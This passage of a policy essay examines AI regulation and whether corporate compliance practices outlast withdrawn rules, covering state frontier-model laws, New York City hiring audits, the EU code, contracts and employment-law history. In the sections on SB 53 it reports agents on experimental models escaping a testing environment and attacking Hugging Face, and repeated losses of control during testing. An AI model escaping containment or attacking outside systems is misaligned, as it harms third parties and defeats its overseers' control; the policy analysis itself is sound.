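Business groups asked for more time. Colorado's attorney general published revised draft rules on October 6, with a letter saying he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. He asked for twelve months after the final rules, a grace period, or at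 least staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also pressed for changes. Crenshaw's argument about later enforcement is the reasoning behind look-back risk, but it also supported the Chamber's request for a delay, so it doesn't show how much companies would spend to reduce that risk.

### Three similar laws on frontier models

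Colorado's retreat was part of a wider change. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have dropped broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, and returned with narrower ones. Some of the narrower bills address catastrophic risk from the most capable models. California passed the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

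All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under them, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control, could kill or badly injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

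| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with stronger internal reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

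For the few companies covered, the state laws are closer to the de facto national standard described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) than to the patchwork described in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). One framework can satisfy all three states, so a developer has little reason to write three, and a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. Illinois's audit examines the company rather than a state-specific version of its model. The laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, wherever it is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

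The duties are therefore non-divisible in Bradford's sense, and the conditions for a California effect seem favorable. But much of the practice came before the law. According to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, the bill turned companies' existing voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field." Car makers redesigned their products to meet California's standards, whereas frontier developers were required to do a version of what they already did. The states added deadlines, penalties and a ban on misleading statements, but their laws do not explain all of the conduct that follows.

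The standard could also be temporary, because each law lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's, so developers would still have to follow Illinois's law if a federal law had no audit requirement and did not preempt it.

### Who supported the laws, and when

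OpenAI's position changed over two years. It opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and later signed a weaker successor, SB 53. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists OpenAI and Meta among the companies that lobbied against SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, then backed the laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

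Both companies endorsed Illinois's audit bill before it passed in May 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Three technology trade groups, including CCIA, opposed it, arguing that certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026, *Show Your Work*). New York had dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry.

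The audit that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted checks only whether a company has followed the act and its own published framework, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. The center, which supports the law, notes that some frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input."

Some donors also funded opposition to the state laws while companies were endorsing them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee started in 2025 that favors a single national policy on AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not strictly contradict OpenAI's position, but they make the company's endorsement of New York's law weaker evidence of what its leaders wanted.

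### An alleged breach of SB 53, and a lawsuit under older law

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated as having "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that, under the framework, this rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

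OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out how little the law requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

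A more serious incident fell outside SB 53. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI disclosed the attack though it had no legal duty to. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for attempts to break into other organizations' systems.

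On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order forcing the company to change its practices. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other laws. Massachusetts likewise used a general consumer law against Earnest.

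The complaint alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards while testing dangerous models and misled the public by promising secure testing environments and close monitoring. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas largely with public material. If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI was resisting scrutiny under existing laws by November, after asking for a stricter law in August.

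### New York City's hiring law

A law can also produce almost no visible response. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500.

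The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. American employment law has long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The city's law does not require an employer to fix or drop a tool with a ratio below 0.8, but publishing such a ratio could help a rejected candidate sue under other laws.

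For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and the required notices from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. City rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs or overrides other considerations, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." This discretion may also explain the good scores, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it.

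New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's help line about hiring tools never reached the right agency. The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. If a new count of the audits posted by employers showed a sharp rise, that would suggest employers had been ignoring the law, while little change would point to the law's narrow definition as the explanation.

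Colorado could face the same problem as the city, because it also lets companies judge whether a tool influences a decision enough for the law to apply. Colorado's broader definition makes the law harder to avoid, but enforcement that relies on complaints from rejected applicants will still miss most violations.

### Signing or refusing the EU's code

The EU's postponement did not affect the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet those duties. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

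Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the original signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the copyright provisions as overreach. No Chinese developer was on the original list.

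The law applies whether or not a company signs the code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same statutory duties as Google, which did, but Meta must show by other means that it meets them and can expect more questions from the Commission. Signatories can point to the code as evidence of compliance. The Commission also said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. For a company that already published a safety framework, signing provided some legal certainty for modest extra effort.

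The signatures are weak evidence of conduct because the Commission could not fine companies under these duties until August 2026, a year after the duties began. Comparing Google's documentation and safety work with Meta's, once the Commission examines both, will be a better test.

### Features kept out of a market

Some companies responded to European rules by delaying products. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open some functions to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after the American launch. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international release, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions.

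Meta went further in 2024, when it said it would withhold its image-processing models from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The license for the Llama 3.2 versions of these models, released that September, did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use them, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta's main concern was privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training.

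Privacy and competition law played a bigger part in these decisions than the AI Act did, and most of them delayed a product rather than withdrawing from the market. A company may also have commercial reasons for a late launch, such as translation work or limited computing capacity, and blaming a regulator puts pressure on that regulator. In 2025, Apple cited its delayed features when it argued that the Digital Markets Act should be repealed or replaced. The delays are real, but companies' explanations for them are less reliable.

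Companies have withheld features from individual American states too, mostly because of laws on biometric data such as face scans. In Illinois, people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Meta switched off face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022, and Amazon's Ring did not offer face recognition in either state when it introduced the feature for its doorbell cameras in December 2025. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the maker of Ash, a chatbot for emotional support, blocked users there and showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators.

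Companies can turn off all of these features by location at little cost, as the cost model predicts. Frontier developers cannot do this under SB 53, because its duties apply to the company and its most capable models. They could avoid these duties only by no longer serving California, where many of them are based.

### Why a company backs one law and fights another

| Company | Supported or signed | Opposed or refused |
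|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New York's and Illinois's laws; SB 53 after signature; the EU code | SB 1047; SB 53 before signature |
| Anthropic | SB 53; Illinois's law; the EU code | Parts of the first version of SB 1047 |
| xAI | The EU code's safety chapter | Colorado's 2024 law; California's law on training data; the rest of the EU code |
| Meta | None of these | SB 53; the EU code |

Compliance costs explain much of how companies have responded. The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed mostly require documents the two companies already produced. Colorado's 2024 law would have required new work to prevent bias. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued over that law in December 2025. According to LawAI, the company claimed that forced disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. The trial court refused to block the law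 while the case proceeded, and xAI appealed.

Competitive advantage is harder to separate from cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an Illinois audit costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.004 percent for one with $50 billion. A large company that already employs safety staff loses little when the law makes smaller rivals hire their own. Supporting a mild law can also head off a harsher one. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. In January 2026 it merged its proposed California ballot measure on chatbots with a competing one from a child safety group, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

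Conviction may also affect how companies respond. Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI opposed it, and xAI later signed the EU's safety chapter but rejected the other chapters. These positions are consistent with worrying about catastrophic risk and disliking rules on bias and copyright, although they also fit xAI's commercial interests. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI and Meta were lobbying against it, so it was not simply following the industry.

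Actions that no law requires are better evidence of a company's commitment than endorsements of laws. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But it had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California declined to require monitoring. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois's 2028 deadline. A company that commissioned one in 2027 and published the results would be doing more than endorsing the law.

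## Obligations that survive in contracts

A firm can owe a duty under a contract with a customer, an investor or a government agency, as well as under a law. Repealing a related law doesn't cancel the contract unless its terms say so. If a loan buyer's contract requires a lender to test its scoring model for bias every year, the lender must keep testing until the contract ends, even after the federal government drops disparate-impact liability. If it stops, the buyer may be able to sue or make it take the loans back.

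Whether an obligation survives depends largely on the contract's wording. Many contracts only require a party to "comply with applicable law," so they require less when a law is withdrawn. A promise to run a particular test every year still applies even if the law no longer requires the test. Some contracts also have a change-of-law clause, which lets either side renegotiate the terms or leave when the rules change.

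Contracts have limits that statutes do not. They bind only the parties, so a rejected applicant usually cannot enforce a testing clause between a lender and a loan buyer. The parties can drop a term by agreement. A court will generally refuse to enforce a promise that a valid law forbids.

### Sending European data to the United States

EU law lets a company send personal data abroad only if the destination protects it adequately or the company supplies its own safeguards. From 2000, American companies could meet this requirement by joining Safe Harbor, a set of privacy principles that the FTC enforced. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, in a case the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems began over Facebook's transfers. The court's main concern was American intelligence agencies' access to the data. In July 2020 the court struck down the replacement, Privacy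 Shield, which more than 5,300 companies had joined.

Firms that lost these arrangements turned to standard contractual clauses, model terms written by the European Commission. The companies sending and receiving the data sign them without changing the wording. The recipient promises to keep the data secure, report government demands for it where the law allows, and let the people the data is about enforce many of the terms.

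The clauses were already common before Privacy Shield was struck down. In a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY, 88 percent of organizations that sent data out of the EU used the clauses and 60 percent used Privacy Shield, so many must have used both. In a late 2020 survey by DigitalEurope and other business groups, 85 percent of companies used the clauses. Those groups opposed strict limits on transfers, so their respondents may not be typical, but the result is close to the 2019 figure.

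In 2020 the court upheld the clauses but told companies to check whether the destination's laws allowed the recipient to comply with them, and to stop sending data if not. In 2021 the Commission issued new clauses, and companies had until December 27, 2022 to replace the old ones. Meta received a record fine in 2023 for transfers made under the clauses, because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency.

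In July 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. About 2,800 companies had joined by the autumn of 2024, roughly half as many as had used Privacy Shield. Many firms that joined kept the clauses as a fallback. Microsoft, for example, certified under the framework and left the clauses in its customer terms. Many software companies' contracts bring the clauses into effect if a court strikes the framework down. Most such contracts are private, so it is hard to say how many firms kept the clauses. The theory of waiting would predict that firms keep them, since this takes little effort compared with the work of signing thousands of them again.

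The framework survived its first court test in September 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements. The Commission had relied on the American privacy oversight board when it approved the framework, but President Trump removed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum.

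The clauses are good evidence that firms will use contracts to fill a gap, but weaker evidence that contracts outlast laws. The EU's restriction on transfers stayed in force throughout, and companies used the clauses to comply with it. If the EU dropped the restriction, they would have little reason to sign the clauses.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

Truck makers in California made a promise meant to hold even if the state lost its power to regulate them. The federal Clean Air Act prohibits states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the ban for California, and other states may then copy California's rules. In July 2023 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the truck makers' trade association and most of the large manufacturers announced the Clean Truck Partnership. CARB agreed to change some rules and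 give manufacturers more time to meet them.

In return, the manufacturers promised to meet the listed California standards "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or CARB's authority. They also promised not to challenge the standards in court. One of those standards required every new medium or heavy truck sold in California from model year 2036 to be zero-emission, and California never obtained a waiver for it. The agreement had no penalty for breaking it, according to *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. PACCAR, one of the manufacturers, said at the time that the deal offered "regulatory certainty."

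On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions revoking California's waivers for its main truck and car rules. Congress had passed them under the Congressional Review Act, which it had also used to repeal the broadband privacy rules. In August the Justice Department told three of the truck makers to stop complying with both the state rules and the Partnership. Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo then told the FTC that the agreement had become unenforceable, and sued CARB. According to Transport Topics, a trade publication, these four companies made 99.9 percent of American retail sales of the heaviest trucks in 2024.

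The manufacturers argued that the Partnership was a way to enforce standards that federal law now preempted. Their trade association also complained, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, that CARB had proposed rule changes without first discussing them, although the deal committed both sides to work together on such changes. California replied that the resolutions were unlawful because the Congressional Review Act covers agency rules and a waiver is not a rule. The EPA had also taken the view that the waivers were not rules when it granted them. The manufacturers had also agreed to the standards knowing that others might challenge the state's authority, as CARB emphasized when it announced the deal.

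CARB meanwhile let manufacturers sell trucks that met only the federal standards, but it reserved in writing the right to enforce its own standards against those trucks later if a court found the resolutions invalid. The truck makers asked the court to remove this risk of later enforcement. The judge, Dena Coggins, declined because the penalties depended on several events that might never happen.

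On October 27, 2025, CARB sued the four companies in state court for breach of contract. It asked the court to make them perform the agreement or, failing that, to award damages or cancel it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America, LLC*. Four days later Judge Coggins barred CARB from enforcing the Partnership while the federal case continued. CARB's suit had given the companies grounds to block enforcement, because it threatened them with immediate harm. She had found no such harm from the state's rules, which CARB was not enforcing. She also found serious doubt that California could use a contract to enforce standards for which it had no waiver.

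The injunction is temporary and doesn't settle whether the Partnership is valid. Both sides asked for a final judgment in spring 2026, and Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026) listed a hearing for August 7. The Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* still showed no ruling in late September. California and ten other states are challenging the resolutions in a separate case.

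A September 2026 ruling on other waivers may help California. The EPA had reclassified four of those waivers as rules in June (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit*, 2026). Mindock (2026) reports in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* that Judge Beryl Howell blocked the change and found California likely to win. Her decision did not restore the truck waivers. The states must also overcome a provision of the Congressional Review Act that limits court review of congressional actions under the Act.

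The Partnership addressed a change of law about as plainly as a contract can, and California went to court to enforce it. So far it has not held the companies to their commitments, partly because California was acting as a regulator. Courts generally give a state more freedom when it is buying something for itself, so a state that set emission terms for trucks it bought would have a stronger case, as would a private freight customer that set similar terms.

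### Federal purchasing terms for AI

The federal government has added obligations to AI contracts while withdrawing rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's instructions on buying AI. The new instructions kept some protections, including a ban on vendors using the government's nonpublic data to train public AI systems without consent. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Contracts must make a vendor pay to remove its model if the government ends the contract because the vendor broke those terms and did not fix the problem.

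These terms apply only to companies that sell to the government, and they don't have to change what other customers get. Anthropic already supplies dedicated models to national security agencies, so a separate government version is practical for at least some large vendors.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A customer can also use a contract to lower a supplier's standards. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a company cannot forbid a use that the law allows, so each repeal of a legal limit automatically widens what the customer may do. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms.

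Anthropic had already loosened its terms to let the department use its Claude models for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used its model. The department had nonetheless given the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

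Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. He said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. The best argument for the department's position is that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier's private policy, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic answered that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous killing. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

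Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, the department then formally labeled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts.

On August 27 the federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the first statute. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's action under the second statute by 2 votes to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude in the department's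 systems, including by contractors, was a security risk that the statute covers.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options after the Washington ruling. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy a model that comes with limits on its use, and the California court said the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor.

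The dispute affected companies that had no part in it. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised defense contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Other AI companies have also seen the possible consequences of refusing the department's terms.

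Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, in an agreement with the department that it announced just after Anthropic's deadline passed. It said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood on signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits. If the full contract does this, it makes the law at signing a contractual standard. But one published passage barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Unless the contract clearly refers to those policies as they stood on signing, the department could weaken the limit by rewriting its own policy.

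### Customers and insurers

Private contracts more often require safeguards. Since September 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, provided that they keep the built-in filters on. A customer that turns the filters off may have to pay for a lawsuit itself. This condition doesn't depend on inspections by a regulator, because Microsoft can refuse to cover the customer when a claim arises.

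Mortgage lenders also have contractual obligations on AI. In March 2026 Freddie Mac began requiring lenders that sell it loans to have written policies for managing AI risks, audit their systems and disclose on request how they use AI. Losing the right to sell loans to Freddie Mac would cost most lenders far more than complying. But a general duty to manage risk gives lenders less reason to test for racial disparities than an explicit duty to do so would. The federal government also controls Freddie Mac, so the administration that withdrew the credit rule could have these requirements changed too.

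Insurers can refuse to cover AI risks or charge for them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims over generative AI from general business liability policies. Some insurers sell special cover for AI after checking the system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, ties its cover to audits against a safety standard it wrote, so a developer that wants the cover must keep meeting the standard regardless of what the law requires. These products are new, and there is little evidence yet that they change how developers behave. An exclusion can also work against safety, since an insurer that pays no AI claims has no reason to check a customer's AI.

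### When a contract holds

Firms are most likely to keep a contractual promise when the other party would lose money from a breach and can detect one. Microsoft would have to pay the copyright claims, and when a customer asks for help, it learns whether the filters were in use. The Defense Department wanted fewer limits on Claude, so no one on the buyer's side defended the limits in Anthropic's contract.

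The wording must also cover a change of law without requiring something the new law forbids. Fallback clauses for European data transfers meet both conditions because they take effect if a court strikes down the transfer framework, and EU law still accepts them. The Clean Truck Partnership provided for a court defeat for California, but it required standards that federal law may not let the state enforce.

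A contract keeps a firm complying only if the expected cost of breach exceeds what the firm saves by stopping. If the chance of later punishment is 10 percent, the hypothetical lender saves $0.3 million a year by limiting its bias tests to strict states. Suppose its loan buyer requires tests everywhere and can return loans, which would cost the lender $0.8 million. Limiting the tests then saves money only if the lender thinks the chance that the buyer will find out and act is below 37.5 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The lender will probably keep testing everywhere if the buyer audits every year, but it won't if the buyer never checks.

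A contractual obligation may also lapse at renewal, because the buyer may have wanted the clause only to protect itself from the withdrawn law. Investors bought more of national banks' mortgages once the 2004 order had removed the risk of state penalties. A loan buyer that required bias tests because it feared disparate-impact claims may likewise drop the requirement from its next contract.

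## Long-run records: do practices outlast the rule?

A contract keeps a practice going for as long as the other party wants it. After that, a firm will continue only if the practice has become useful to it or people inside the firm defend it. To find out whether firms do continue, researchers need records that run for years after a duty ends, and American employment law has the best ones. The record for AI safety practices begins only in 2023, but it already covers a change of government and the federal government's partial return to the subject.

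### Employers that stopped being federal contractors

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required companies with sizable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace, identify the jobs in which it employed too few minority workers, and set goals and timetables. Thousands of employers left this layer of rules at different times when they lost their contracts, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still forbade them to discriminate.

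Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed such employers through the workforce reports that larger firms file with the government each year. He used an event study, which aligns firms by the year an event happened to them and compares the years before and after with firms that never experienced it. His main sample covers 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped, between 1978 and 2004. The comparison group is about 162,000 workplaces that never had a federal contract.

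Before a workplace became a contractor, the Black share of its employees moved in line with the comparison group. Over the next five years, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points relative to that group. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the workplace stopped being a contractor, and the gains were still visible more than a decade later. At a typical workplace of 170 people, 0.8 points is one or two employees. Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

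In his main estimates, losing the contract slowed growth in the Black share from about 0.32 points a year just before the duty ended to about 0.17 points a year afterward, which is close to the rate when employers first became contractors. In a smaller sample of workplaces with complete records, growth did not slow.

Former contractors also tended to shrink, so the Black share of their workforce could have risen only because other employees left faster. Miller split the sample to check this and found much the same pattern at the 43 percent of workplaces that grew, where the number of Black employees kept rising.

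### Were they waiting for the duty to return?

The theory of waiting may explain this, because an employer that might win another contract has a reason to keep recruiters and procedures that would be expensive to rebuild. Miller tested this explanation in two ways.

He first measured how likely former contractors were to become contractors again. After one year without a contract, about 25 percent held one the next year. After four years only about 8 percent did, hardly more than among employers that had never been contractors. The Black share of former contractors' employees nevertheless kept rising.

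Miller then compared employers that later won another contract with those that never did. If employers had kept their practices in case the duty returned, those with better prospects of another contract should have kept more of them, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The test is imperfect because Miller had to infer employers' expectations from what happened later. It is still the most direct evidence available on this explanation, and in this case it counts against it.

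Miller's explanation is that the duty made employers invest in "screening capital", his term for better ways of finding and judging applicants. An employer that hires mostly through its workers' friends knows little about people outside those networks. To meet its goals without lowering its standards, it might train recruiters, write job tests or build ties with schools. Once it has paid for these methods, they help it find good workers of every race, so it has no reason to drop them when the duty ends.

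Miller's evidence for this account is suggestive. Earlier surveys had found that contractors used more formal hiring methods than similar noncontractors. Large employers, which also screen more carefully, had higher Black shares, and an employer's Black share tended to rise as it grew. But Miller cannot rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their opinions of Black workers after hiring more of them, or new Black employees referring friends.

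In this example the practice paid for itself after the employer had covered the initial cost. A lender's bias tests might lead it to a model that predicts default better. It would then keep the model but have less reason to keep paying for the tests.

The employers Miller studied also stopped being subject to the duty one at a time, while it still applied to their competitors and the law against discrimination stayed in place. A national repeal would change what every firm's competitors and advisers treat as normal. The duty may also have become less effective. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper that adapts Miller's method to data from 2000 to 2014, finds that becoming a contractor had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Enforcement was light by then, and Miller notes that the government reviewed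 about 1 percent of covered workplaces in 2004.

When firms keep practices after a rule stops applying to them, the rule's effect also looks smaller than it was. Earlier studies understated the duty's effect because they compared current contractors with all other employers, including former contractors that had kept their new hiring practices. Comparing lenders in strict states with lenders elsewhere after the 2026 credit rule could lead to the same error if many lenders outside the strict states keep their tests.

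### Programs that changed their names

*How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) traces what employers did between 1961 and 1996. During the 1970s, active enforcement and vague legal standards led employers to hire equal opportunity specialists, who designed programs to keep the employers out of legal trouble. The Reagan administration cut enforcement for all employers in the early 1980s. The programs survived because the specialists defended them by presenting the same practices as a way to run a business more efficiently, under the name of diversity management.

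In *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*, a review of four decades of research, Dobbin and Kalev (2021) report that the number of personnel experts grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, while the labor force grew threefold. These experts also began to call themselves specialists in human resources, diversity and compliance. Because the federal government had not defined compliance, they could propose their own measures, and judges often accepted whatever most firms were doing. The vague law may therefore have produced a larger corporate response than a precise one would have.

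A practice that staff want to keep isn't necessarily effective. Dobbin and Kalev conclude that many popular measures, such as diversity training aimed at managers' biases, mostly failed or backfired, and that firms rarely adopted the changes to recruitment and promotion that worked. Cheap measures were the most widely adopted. Almost every firm eventually had a sexual harassment complaint procedure, which it could copy from a website, but fewer paid for a diversity department.

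Survival can mean that results last or that programs do. Miller measured results, namely who worked at a firm, and found that they lasted. Kelly and Dobbin followed the programs, which could last whether or not they achieved anything.

The work of privacy officers shows in more detail how staff keep a practice going. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. The officers gave more weight to the FTC's broad power over unfair and deceptive conduct, which had unpredictable limits, and to state laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches than to detailed privacy statutes. When a competitor had to announce a breach, the officers could use the news to ask their own executives for money. They compared methods through their professional association, and the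 more influential of them placed privacy staff inside product teams, where they could object before a product was finished.

These officers had a budget, access to senior executives and colleagues elsewhere who would notice if a firm fell behind. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose successful officers, relied on what those officers told them, and did the interviews while outside pressure on privacy was growing. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a practice becomes established than of how long it would last after a rule is withdrawn. Two of the supports the officers described, news coverage of breaches and an unpredictable regulator, also depend on other rules staying in force.

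### When government opposes the practice

In the 1980s the federal government mostly lost interest in affirmative action. When Reagan administration officials tried to end the requirements of Executive Order 11246 in 1985, the National Association of Manufacturers, a leading business group, opposed the change, and the order stayed in place. Employers ran no serious legal risk by continuing affirmative action.

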